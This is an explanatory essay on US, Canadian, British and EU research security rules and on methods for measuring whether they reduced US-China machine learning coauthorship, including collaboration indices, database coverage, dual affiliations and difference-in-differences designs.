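# Do Research Security Rules Change Academic Machine Learning Collaboration?

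## What research security rules are and how they reach researchers

Research security refers to measures meant to stop foreign states from gaining sensitive knowledge or influence through research ties. Governments had long classified their secrets and controlled the export of weapons technology. Since 2018, mainly with China in mind, they have added rules for ordinary university research, most of it unclassified and intended for publication. The United States has gone furthest. Canada, Britain and the European Union also have rules, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs an online portal that collects national policies.

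The dispute over whether research security measures changed who works with whom in machine learning is mostly about cause. The first prosecutions of American academics came shortly before a pandemic closed borders. In the same years, Chinese universities were getting better at machine learning and had less need of American partners. Either the border closures or the reduced need for partners could lower the number of joint papers without any rule. The effects of the rules also need to be assessed separately, because a visa refusal and a grant condition affect different people, through different offices and with different delays. Some of the best-known rules do not legally forbid joint papers.

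Research security rules are awkward to apply to machine learning. Two people can write a paper with laptops and access to a computing cluster, then post the text and code online for anyone to read. They seldom ship a sample or an instrument that a customs officer could stop. A government that wants to prevent the collaboration has to act on the researchers, their employers, their visas or their grants.

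An invented case helps distinguish the routes. A professor at an American state university holds a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science. She wants to write a paper on cheaper ways to train image models with a former doctoral student who now teaches at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2017, they could have started work right away.

### Fear of prosecution

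The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, and ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors used existing statutes, and the programme did not ban any collaboration. They usually accused academics of hiding a Chinese post, salary or grant from a US agency or university, rather than of spying. Such concealment can be charged as a false statement or as wire fraud. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, separately pursued undisclosed foreign ties through letters to universities.

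Coauthorship was never a crime, but a published paper, even one on image models, is a public record of a tie. It lists affiliations and funders, which an investigator can compare with the forms a professor signed. Suppose a professor once held a visiting title at Shanghai Jiao Tong and forgot to report it. A joint paper with researchers there would reveal the omission. Even a professor who has done nothing wrong may decide that such a paper is not worth the risk. A chilling effect occurs when researchers give up lawful work or partnerships for fear of scrutiny. It can reach people in fields that prosecutors never looked at, and there is no reason for it to stop when the programme ends.

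The duty to disclose remained after the China Initiative ended, and it became stricter. NSF's *Policies and Procedures* explains a notice that implements parts of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Universities must keep documents that back up what senior staff report as other support, and those staff must take research security training. NSF's *Important Notice* lists as already in effect a prohibition that applies to current members of "malign foreign talent recruitment" programmes. These are, roughly, schemes through which a government of concern pays researchers in other countries on terms that are improper under US law. These rules don't forbid the paper either, but they add to the statements about foreign ties that the professor and her university have to get right.

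### Lists of institutions

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods and technology. The department added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek that October, and the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020. For most listed organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the export regulations, including ordinary goods that would not otherwise need one. An American university therefore needs a licence to ship a server to the Harbin institute, but its staff can still write a paper with someone there, for a reason explained below.

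The Pentagon keeps a separate list, under section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, of foreign research institutions it considers a security risk to US-funded research. Kharon, a research firm that traces the military links of Chinese organisations, reports that the list has grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Early versions mostly named China's defence universities and a few military academies. Later versions added dozens of service academies and defence laboratories, then civilian universities. The latest expansion added Fudan, Shandong and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

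Being on this list used to serve mainly as a warning. Since October 2025, the start of fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution. According to Kharon, the ban covers grants and contracts, includes the use of equipment from listed institutions, and applies to all employees of the university that receives the money. The department has also told researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may hurt their eligibility for federal funding. This matters to the invented professor even though the Pentagon does not fund her work, because a paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong today could hurt her chances if she applies for a defence grant in two years.

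### Why export controls miss most academic machine learning

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even inside an American laboratory. On its own, this rule would require licences for a good part of engineering research.

The fundamental research exclusion prevents this. It comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any work that national security requires it to control. Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations puts this policy into law. It excludes technology or software that arises during, or results from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The section defines fundamental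 research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. A neighbouring section excludes material that is already public.

The professor and her former student pass this test easily, because they intend to publish the method and the code, and no sponsor can veto publication. The exclusion covers the months of video calls and half-working code before the paper as well as the finished paper, since the legal test is whether they intend to publish. His employer's presence on the Entity List doesn't change this, because the list requires a licence only for items that the regulations cover, and they don't cover this work.

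The exclusion does not cover hardware, so she cannot post him a restricted chip. It does not apply if a company pays for the project and reserves the right to suppress the results for commercial reasons. It also does not cover confidential material from outside, such as a chipmaker's unpublished software. Nor does it apply to Treasury sanctions, which rest on other laws and can cover services to a sanctioned university. Commerce came closest to controlling machine learning models themselves with a January 2025 rule on the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of models trained with the most computation. The rule exempted published weights, and the department announced that May that it would withdraw the rule.

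The Entity List, the measure that gets the most attention, does not legally restrict the typical academic machine learning paper, but it can still affect collaboration by making institutions cautious. In May 2019 the IEEE, the engineering society that publishes many computing journals and conference proceedings, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers because Huawei had just been added to the list. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. University lawyers have the same incentive to be cautious, because they get little credit for working out exactly what is permitted. If joint papers with a listed university decline, one possible explanation is this kind of over-compliance, since the law does not prohibit the papers themselves.

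### Visas

Presidential Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed on May 29, 2020, suspends the entry of certain Chinese nationals who seek a student or exchange visa for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have or have had ties, through study, employment, research or funding, to an organisation in China that supports the country's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the policy of putting civilian research to military use. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. The Biden administration left the proclamation in place. The State Department has not published a list of these organisations, so applicants and the professors who offer them places cannot look up in advance whether the proclamation applies.

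The visa ban affects papers less directly. When a consular officer refuses a doctoral student a visa, the American laboratory loses the papers he would have written there over five years, though he may write similar ones in Harbin or Toronto. A Chinese student working in Michigan lists a Michigan affiliation on his papers, so his absence removes American papers from the data but not necessarily any US-China collaborations. If he stays in China and works with the same professor by video, the ban could even create an international coauthorship that would not otherwise exist.

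Britain's nearest equivalent is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Nationals of most countries outside a group of close partners need a certificate before they start postgraduate study in certain sensitive subjects, and since 2021 the requirement has also covered researchers. Unlike the American proclamation, the scheme takes into account what applicants will work on as well as where they come from.

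### Conditions on money

Research funders can attach conditions that export law could not impose. The oldest American example is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in NASA's budget since 2011. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies without special clearance, which involves the FBI. Klein (2026), writing for a company that sells grant-application software, calls it the singular example of a hard, country-specific collaboration ban in US grant practice and says it functions mostly as a plain prohibition. The amendment has little direct effect on machine learning, because NASA funds little of the field, but it is relevant here as a template.

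Canada chose a narrower design. The government announced its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern in January 2024 and applied it to grant competitions from that May. The policy includes a list of sensitive technology areas, among them artificial intelligence and big data, and a list of about a hundred research organisations with military or state-security links, most of them Chinese. The federal granting agencies refuse an application only if the project aims to advance a listed technology and a researcher on the grant is affiliated with or supported by a listed organisation. The policy therefore doesn't block a grant for work on medieval poetry with a listed university. Because it is meant to restrict only sensitive work, Canada is the first place to look for evidence on whether a rule can do that without affecting other research.

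The EU's central text on research security is a non-binding recommendation that the EU Council adopted in May 2024. It asks member states and universities to assess risks case by case and does not name any country. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, can limit participation in particular calls for security reasons. The British government relies on guidance, an advice team for universities and the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets ministers block the acquisition of sensitive assets, including intellectual property in artificial intelligence, but an ordinary coauthored paper does not transfer such assets.

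### The American position in December 2026

Two proposals would change the American picture considerably. Press coverage sometimes treats them as settled, and in early December neither was in force.

NSF announced the first in a letter of July 8, 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a change from case-by-case approval of risky partnerships to a full ban. Under the letter, senior staff on an NSF award may not collaborate on the funded research with any organisation on certain US government lists, or with its employees. They also may not hold a post at such an organisation or take research support from it while the award lasts. The researchers and their university must both certify compliance when they submit a proposal.

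Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts twelve lists that the policy would cover. They come from the Pentagon, the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments, the communications regulator and the customs service. The compliance office at the University of California, San Francisco points out that these lists differ in their legal basis, purpose and restrictions. NSF would attach the same consequence to all of them. A grant condition can in this way bypass the fundamental research exclusion. An NSF-funded professor can now lawfully coauthor a paper with a company on the Entity List, but the new policy would prohibit this without any change in export law.

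The policy would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a passage from *Science* magazine reproduced in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, with hundreds of leading universities, laboratories and other bodies on the lists. But Tsinghua University, one of the most productive machine learning institutions in the world, is not listed, according to a Chinese summary of the same magazine's reporting, 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026). A professor who must give up a partner in Shanghai could look for one at Tsinghua, so the policy might displace some collaborations rather than end them.

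The letter does not specify what "collaborating" means, the detail that matters most to anyone who counts papers. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a note from the law firm Steptoe, advises universities that the term might include joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data. The University of Kentucky told its staff that NSF had indicated coauthorship could be affected and seemed to be interpreting the term broadly. According to 观察者网, an official of COGR, an association of research universities, objected that people who sign a paper together have not always worked together, but added that NIH treats coauthorship as one factor in deciding whether a grantee has broken the rules.

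Steptoe warns that a false certification may bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, sue over false claims for public money. The law covers reckless false claims as well as deliberate ones. The firm recommends that universities route NSF applications through a central office instead of letting faculty prepare them alone. The grant condition therefore brings back the fear that the China Initiative produced, and adds a form to sign at the start of every project. The invented professor could keep her Shanghai paper by writing it without NSF money, but she would have to show that no student on the grant had helped and that no grant-funded computer had run the experiments, and many people would drop the coauthor instead.

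NSF has since softened the wider package of grant rules but kept the ban it contains. In November, FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 American biological and biomedical societies, commented on the revised draft of October 28. It thanked the agency for tying the ban to named lists and for keeping a protection for international conferences and open, reciprocal scientific exchange. The second comment period closed on November 27. A week later, McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, still described the restrictions as proposed and reported that research organisations worried they could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. In a presentation, NSF (2026) gave a target of early to mid fiscal 2027 for the new guidance, or between October 2026 and the middle of 2027.

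Any fall in coauthorship so far therefore cannot be a response to the NSF ban taking effect, but it could be a response to the expectation that it would. Before the policy was final, the University of Kentucky asked researchers with international partners on current or planned NSF projects to come forward for screening, and other universities sent similar notices. Some professors will have changed their plans after reading them.

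The other proposal is much broader. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets government-wide terms for federal grants, published it jointly with nearly 50 agencies on May 29, 2026. OMB argues in the Federal Register (2026) that grant money should not support recipients who partner with "our foreign adversaries". The operative clause, a new section 200.220, would prohibit using federal funds for "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign party (quoted in LexBlog). *OMB Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes an exception where there is a compelling interest.

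The OMB text goes further beyond the Wolf Amendment than the usual comparison suggests. The Wolf Amendment binds one agency and restricts bilateral work, which leaves room for projects with many countries. The OMB text also names multilateral work. In *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, Song (2026) reports that a Chicago physicist objects. He took part in the discovery of the Higgs boson, a project with scientists from dozens of countries, including some adversaries. He expects such experiments would continue without American leadership.

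OMB planned to put the rule into effect on October 1 but did not. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of Washington Post reporting, attributes the delay to a stopgap funding bill and gives December as the new date. It also reports that the rule drew nearly half a million public comments, and that about 88 percent of the 50,000 the Post analysed were negative. FASEB called the rule "not yet final" on November 24, and McLean (2026), in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, described it as proposed on December 7. NSF removed the passages anticipating the rule from its own draft and intends to wait for the final text.

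A US House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would forbid anyone with a federal research award to use the money to collaborate on research with organisations on US restricted lists or with individuals associated with them. The bill resembles the NSF policy, but it would apply to every agency and be harder for a later administration to undo.

The OMB rule would go further than either, because it would consider a collaborator's country as well as whether their institution is on a list. 观察者网 names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries of concern. The professor's former student could comply with the NSF ban by taking a job at Tsinghua, but he would have to leave China to comply with the OMB rule.

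## How to tell whether a rule changed collaboration

To tell whether a rule changed collaboration, an analyst has to estimate how many joint papers researchers would have written without it. Analysts usually base this estimate on earlier years, similar partnerships that the rule did not affect, or both. They choose an outcome, find data on it, pick a comparison group and a time window, and then test whether some other cause could have produced the same pattern. Published studies disagree in large part because they make different choices at each step.

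### Choosing the outcome

The usual proxy for collaboration is coauthorship, in which two or more people, institutions or countries share authorship of one paper. If the invented professor publishes with her former student in Shanghai, their addresses make the paper a US-China collaboration. *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index* (Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Bu and colleagues, 2020) calls coauthorship one of the best-documented signs of a research relationship but warns that some joint efforts never end in a publication. A year of video calls about a method that fails, for example, would not be counted. Coauthorship also gives equal weight to someone who designed the whole study and someone who lent a dataset.

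Patent records list the inventors, usually with an address, and the applicants who will own the rights. Co-patenting (inventors or applicants from different organisations or countries on one patent) can reveal commercial work that a company would never publish in a paper. It is a poor measure of academic machine learning collaboration, because researchers publish most of the field's methods directly in papers and open code. It can also make work within one company look like international collaboration. When Microsoft files a patent on work that its Beijing laboratory did with colleagues near Seattle, the patent has inventors in two countries but only one employer. Most patent offices publish applications only after 18 months, so a recent rule may have no visible effect on patents yet.

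Grant records capture an earlier stage than publications, when researchers state whom they intend to work with. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article from an Australian security think tank, reports that Australian Research Council funding for projects with China-based collaborators fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Funding figures respond faster than publications do, but the cause of a drop like this is unclear, since the council may have turned down more of these projects or applicants may have stopped naming Chinese partners. Award data also omit applications that nobody submitted and unfunded work, and machine learning researchers can do quite a lot with only their laptops. For a rule that operates through grants, it makes sense to look at awards first and then check whether joint papers also declined, because a researcher may leave a partner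 off an application and still publish with them.

### Counts, shares and expected numbers

An analyst who measures collaboration by coauthorship still has to choose between the number of joint papers and their share of all papers, and the two can move in opposite directions. The table shows this for China's output in Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of journals and conference proceedings, using figures for all fields from Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*.

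| China's papers in Scopus | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 | +117% |
| Domestic-only papers | 464,000 | 1,080,000 | +133% |
| International papers | 140,000 | 230,000 | +64% |
| International share | 23% | 18% | −24% |

The international share is the fraction of a country's papers that have at least one author based in another country. Between 2018 and 2025, China's share fell by about a quarter while its international papers grew by almost two thirds, because its domestic-only papers more than doubled. Had the share stayed at its 2018 level, China would have published about 304,000 international papers in 2025, which is 74,000 more than it did. Had the number of international papers stayed at its 2018 level, China would have published 90,000 fewer than it did. Neither a constant share nor a constant number is a well-justified estimate of what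 would have happened without research security rules.

Collaboration between two countries can be measured as a share of either country's papers. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that the share of American AI papers written with Chinese collaborators was rising, while the share of Chinese AI papers written with American collaborators had slipped since 2017. Whether collaboration appears to be declining can therefore depend on which country's papers are in the denominator.

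One way around this is to compare the observed number of joint papers with the number to expect from the size of both countries' output. If authors chose partners without regard to borders, the expected number of papers between countries *x* and *y* would be

$$E_{xy} = \frac{P_x \times P_y}{P}$$

where $P_x$ and $P_y$ are the two countries' total papers and $P$ is the world total. The index divides the observed joint papers, $C_{xy}$, by this expectation:

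$$R_{xy} = \frac{C_{xy}}{E_{xy}} = \frac{C_{xy} \times P}{P_x \times P_y}$$

A ratio above 1 means the two countries collaborate more than their size alone would predict. *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners* (2026) uses this kind of ratio, called relative intensity of collaboration.

In a hypothetical world that publishes 1,000,000 papers a year, the United States publishes 200,000 and China 250,000, including 20,000 joint papers. The expected number of joint papers is 50,000, so the index is 0.4. A few years later, the world publishes 1,250,000 papers, China 500,000 and the United States still 200,000, including 24,000 joint papers. The expected number is now 80,000, so the index has fallen to 0.3. Over the same period, the number of joint papers rose by a fifth, their share of American papers rose from 10 to 12 percent, and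 their share of Chinese papers fell from 8 to 4.8 percent. All four measures are accurate, so an advocate could cite whichever one suited the case.

Most papers have authors from only one country, so an index based on total output is usually below 1. Many analysts therefore use international papers instead of total papers. In the version that Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues trace back to the early 1990s, $P_x$ and $P_y$ become each country's total collaborations with other countries, and $P$ becomes the total among all the countries in the data. This version measures whether China is unusually common among Americans' foreign partners, and it is less affected by a boom in domestic papers. Its value also depends on which countries the analyst includes, so leaving out an important partner changes the index for the others.

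Adjusting for size doesn't fully adjust for capacity to collaborate. If most of China's extra papers come from provincial universities whose staff have never had foreign partners, the expected number of joint papers rises and the index falls, even if the researchers who used to work with Americans still do.

When a paper has authors in several countries, whole counting gives each country one full paper. Fractional counting divides the paper among them, so a paper with three American authors and one Chinese author counts as three quarters of a paper for the United States and one quarter for China. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), an official American report on research output, uses whole counts for collaboration and fractional counts for output, and warns that the two are not directly comparable. Dividing its collaboration count by its output count would overstate the international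 share.

### Choosing the data

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which databases built around journals cover unevenly. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the standard databases omit or inaccurately record papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two of the field's oldest conferences. They downloaded 20,549 papers from the conference websites and extracted the affiliations from the PDFs. Their software could not confidently match about one in eight of the distinct affiliation strings to a known institution, and resolving the difficult cases by hand took about 35 hours.

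Leaving out conference papers skews the topics a study covers. Half of the nearly 500,000 AI papers that Zhou and colleagues collected came from conferences. These leaned towards robotics and deep learning, while the journal articles leaned towards two older approaches, fuzzy logic and expert systems. A study based on journals could therefore find that a rule had no effect on AI collaboration when it had mostly observed work that the rule wasn't meant to protect. It could equally find an effect that doesn't appear in papers from the main conferences.

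OpenAlex, a free database that covers both journals and conferences, is the obvious alternative, and the OECD uses it for its public charts of AI collaboration. But according to the OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note*, only about 51 percent of AI publications have known author affiliations. Papers without affiliations can't be counted as international, so the totals are too low. The gap also varies from year to year, which can distort trends. The note attributes a drop in the 2024 data to changes in how OpenAlex processed its records and to interruptions in supply. Canada's grant policy took effect in May 2024, so an analyst could mistake this drop for an effect of the policy.

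The OECD series is also revised, so two downloads a few months apart can give different values for the same year (*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, 2025). *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) describes a check of papers from CNKI, a large Chinese database, that found records in which OpenAlex had kept only the first author. An international paper recorded this way is counted as domestic.

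Scopus is better curated, but the curation also affects the numbers. It requires an English title and abstract, which leaves out some Chinese work, most of it presumably domestic. The National Science Board also removes journals and proceedings it considers substandard, which removed about 7 percent of China's articles between 2008 and 2023, and about 9 percent of computer and information sciences articles worldwide. If the removed Chinese papers were mostly domestic, the filter raises the share of China's papers with international coauthors without any change in collaboration.

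Which papers count as international collaborations depends on the database. Web of Science treats Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) had to count papers between mainland and Hong Kong authors as international. This matters in machine learning because Hong Kong's universities are strong in the field and work closely with laboratories across the border in Shenzhen.

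For machine learning, the best approach is probably to collect papers directly from the main conferences. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025), a paper on the environmental cost of AI, did this for ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, using the conference websites and OpenReview, which hosts the reviewing process. Some affiliations were still missing or too vague to assign to a country. The paper reports how many for each conference and year, so readers can see whether these gaps are growing.

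### Researchers with two affiliations

Country data come from the addresses on a paper, so a paper written by one professor who lists both Michigan and Tsinghua can count as a US-China collaboration. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* acknowledges that institutional measures may overstate collaboration where double affiliations are common. *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (Tong and Yang, 2023) found that about 6 percent of papers in 2021 had a first or corresponding author with affiliations in more than one country. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (2019) reports that China was the most common location of foreign affiliations held by US-based researchers in the late 2010s.

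American prosecutors and funders targeted these second posts. Suppose the Michigan professor reads about the China Initiative and removes an honorary Tsinghua title from her byline. If she wrote the paper alone or with Michigan colleagues, the data will show one fewer US-China collaboration, even though nobody has stopped working together. Tong and Yang found that the share of China's papers led by authors with posts in two countries had been falling since 2018. An analysis for *Nature*, described in *Scientific American*, found that the number of researchers with both US and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021. Some of these researchers will have given up jobs and collaborators, while others will only have stopped listing a title.

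An analyst can fairly easily distinguish a change in collaboration from a change in listed affiliations by counting joint papers in two ways. The ordinary count includes any paper with both American and Chinese addresses. The strict count includes a paper only if one author has solely American addresses and another has solely Chinese ones. If the ordinary count falls and the strict count doesn't, the rule mainly changed which affiliations authors list.

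Authors' addresses also don't always show ties between the two countries, since a Chinese researcher in Michigan may share a lot with friends in Beijing without writing a paper with them. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that papers by Chinese-born researchers in the United States far outnumbered papers with addresses in both countries, as did papers by those who had returned to China.

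### Choosing the comparison group

A simple before-and-after comparison credits the rule with everything that changed in the meantime. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group the rule affected:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the average outcome in the affected (or "treated") group and $C$ is the average in the comparison group.

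Suppose American and Chinese researchers publish 1,000 joint machine learning papers a year before an American rule and 900 after it. Over the same years, joint papers between European and Chinese researchers, whom the rule does not cover, rise from 600 to 650. The European figures suggest that US-China papers would also have grown by 50 without the rule, so its estimated effect is (900 − 1,000) − (650 − 600), or −150 papers a year rather than −100.

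Difference-in-differences needs three assumptions, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) names as parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover. Parallel trends means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, even if they started at different levels. No anticipation means that nobody reacted before the rule began, and no spillover means that it had no effect on the comparison group. Research security rules make all three assumptions harder to satisfy.

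The assumption of no spillover is the most likely to fail, because researchers can switch partners. Suppose 40 of the 650 Europe-China papers come from Chinese researchers who would otherwise have written them with Americans. Without the rule, Europe-China papers would have risen by only 10, to 610. US-China papers would presumably also have risen by 10, so the rule reduced them by 110. The estimate of 150 is too large by 40 because it counts each displaced paper twice, once as a US-China loss and once as a Europe-China gain. China's total loss of international papers is only 70, since the 40 displaced papers were still written with Europeans.

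Fear can also spill over, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If European universities copied American caution and gave up 30 papers with China, Europe-China papers would have reached 680 without the rule. The true effect on US-China papers would then be −180, but the method would still return −150. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that, with spillovers, the method generally estimates the effect on the treated group minus the indirect effect on the comparison group. Researchers cannot determine the size or direction of either effect from the estimate alone. In a simulation of a related method, *Three's a crowd* (2026) found an error equal to the size of the spillover times the fraction of the comparison group it reached. So it helps to find a comparison group that few displaced partners could join.

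The most careful attempt to do this for the China Initiative is by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*. They compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American coauthors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. To limit spillover, they left out anyone who had coauthors in both regions. They also sorted researchers by their papers from 2008 to 2012, years before the period they studied, so that a researcher's response to the rules could not affect which group he was in. For the effect on collaboration itself, they compared the first group's later papers with Americans to the second group's later papers with Europeans. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), the slides for an earlier version, they wrote the basic model as a regression:

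$$y_{it} = \beta_1(\text{Treated}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta_2\,\text{Treated}_i + \beta_3\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The outcome $y_{it}$ might be the number of papers that researcher *i* published in year *t*. $\text{Treated}$ equals 1 for researchers who relied on Americans and 0 for others, and $\text{Post}$ equals 1 after 2018 and 0 before then. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures any constant difference between the groups, $\beta_3$ measures the change they shared, and $\beta_1$ is the difference-in-differences estimate. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

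The study leaves out researchers with coauthors in both regions. They were on average more productive and more cited than those in the sample, so they include many of the people a security official would worry about most. Computer science is also only one of the 16 fields in the sample, and several of the outcomes depend on papers in top journals, a weak measure for people who publish at NeurIPS.

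Comparing two groups of researchers who already had foreign partners tends to miss partnerships that never formed. A doctoral student in Beijing who decides in 2020 not to email a professor in Illinois is in neither group. National totals do reflect her decision, but an analyst can detect such losses only with a good estimate of how many papers there would otherwise have been. Aghion and colleagues found that American collaborations fell about half as much, relative to earlier levels, in their sample as in the aggregate data, and they suggest that many of the lost collaborations would have been new ones. Surveys can ask people about partners they never approached, though respondents may misremember their reasons.

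### When the trends already differed

Parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened without the rule, so nobody can verify it directly. The usual check is to compare trends in the years before the rule. In the invented example, suppose US-China papers had fallen from 1,050 to 1,000 one period earlier, while Europe-China papers had risen from 550 to 600. The difference between the two changes would have been −100 before the rule existed. If that trend continued, it accounts for 100 of the 150 papers, and the rule accounts for the other 50.

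US-China collaboration was probably weakening before the China Initiative. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly countries prefer each other as partners, after adjusting for distance and for how much each city publishes. The US-China preference was falling from 2015, three years before the initiative began. An estimate that uses 2017 as the baseline and attributes the whole later decline to policy will be too large if the preference would have kept falling anyway.

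Another check is a placebo test, in which the analyst pretends that the rule began in a year when nothing happened and runs the same calculation. If the imaginary rule also seems to have an effect, the groups were diverging for other reasons. Aghion and colleagues ran this test with an invented start date of 2010 and researchers active in the early 2000s.

Whether trends look parallel also depends on the scale, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains. Suppose there is no rule, and US-China papers grow from 1,000 to 1,100 while Europe-China papers grow from 600 to 660, an increase of 10 percent for each. The true effect is zero, but the method gives a gain of 40 papers if it uses counts. It gives the correct answer if it uses logarithms, which track proportional change. Proportional change is usually the more sensible choice for collaborations that differ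 a lot in size and grow quickly, as in machine learning, but a study should show both.

### When several shocks coincide

A European comparison group removes changes that affect American and European partners equally, but it doesn't separate one American measure from another. The NIH investigations and the China Initiative began within months of each other in 2018, and the first Entity List additions of AI companies and the visa proclamation followed within two years. Aghion and colleagues say that their "China Initiative" variable covers all the new American restrictions of 2018. It therefore estimates the effect of those restrictions combined, and can't be used to determine whether prosecutions alone would have had the same effect.

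To isolate the effect of one measure, an analyst can compare people it affected with similar people it didn't. For the Entity List, an analyst could compare the Harbin Institute of Technology with an unlisted Chinese engineering university of similar strength. For the NIH investigations, the comparison could be between researchers with NIH money and NSF grantees in neighbouring fields. These narrower designs handle coincident shocks better because the pandemic and the general political mood affected both groups. But displacement is a bigger problem for them, since an American who drops a partner at Harbin may well find a new one at the comparison university.

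Small numbers also make effects hard to detect. If a listed university publishes 30 machine learning papers a year with American coauthors, chance will typically move that number by five or six. A drop of a fifth caused by a rule would be hard to distinguish from that variation, so a finding of "no significant effect" at such a university does not show that the rule had none. Pooling many listed universities helps, provided they were listed at different dates or have good comparisons.

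### Choosing the time window

The window has to start several years before the rule so that researchers can check the earlier trend. It should also leave out the period when people could anticipate the rule. Aghion and colleagues left out 2016 and 2017 in the earlier version of their paper because Donald Trump's election might have led researchers to expect restrictions. Any study of the NSF ban that uses the ban's start date as the first day of treatment will have the same problem, because universities began screening projects while the policy was still a draft.

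How long a study must track papers after a rule takes effect depends on the publication lag. In much of science, a paper that appears in 2019 reports work that began in 2016 or 2017, so a rule from late 2018 could hardly have prevented it. Machine learning papers appear sooner. NeurIPS takes submissions around May and meets in December, and authors often post a preprint months earlier. A decision to drop a coauthor can therefore show up in the conference record within a year.

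Some measures also take longer than others to affect collaboration. Fear of prosecution can end a project immediately. A grant condition usually applies only to new awards, so its effect builds up as older grants run out over three to five years. A refused visa prevents papers that would have appeared over the length of a doctorate. A study that stops two years after each measure will therefore tend to rank the effect of prosecutions above those of visa refusals and grant conditions, whatever their eventual effects.

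The latest year in any database is also incomplete. Wagner and Cai took their 2021 figures from Web of Science on January 28, 2022, and noted that the database would keep adding 2021 papers for months. Late records affect raw counts most, but they also distort shares if conference proceedings arrive later than journal articles, or Chinese records later than American ones.

### Testing for other causes

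If an American rule changed collaboration, the change should appear mainly in partnerships with Americans, and most strongly among the people and institutions the rule covered. It should appear after the rule's date plus the time papers take to be published. The number of joint papers should fall below its earlier trend, and their share of the growing total should also fall. Three other developments could produce part of this pattern. A researcher told Times Higher Education that such trends are "difficult to disentangle" because they happened at the same time, but their expected effects are not all the same.

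The pandemic closed borders from early 2020, and China kept strict entry rules until January 2023. If travel restrictions caused the decline in collaboration, China's joint papers with both Europe and the United States should have fallen, starting in late 2020 or 2021, and recovered a year or two after flights resumed. Fields that need a shared laboratory should also have suffered more than machine learning. Wagner and Cai compared US-China with EU-China papers, found a decline only in US-China papers, and dated its start to 2019. They concluded that politics mattered more than the pandemic. The comparison between partners is good evidence. The timing is weaker evidence, because in their data US-China papers were still 2.71 percent of world output in 2019 and fell to 2.36 percent over the next two years. The pattern also varied within Europe. Research Professional News' *US-China research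 collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019* cites OECD figures in which British papers with China also fell in 2021.

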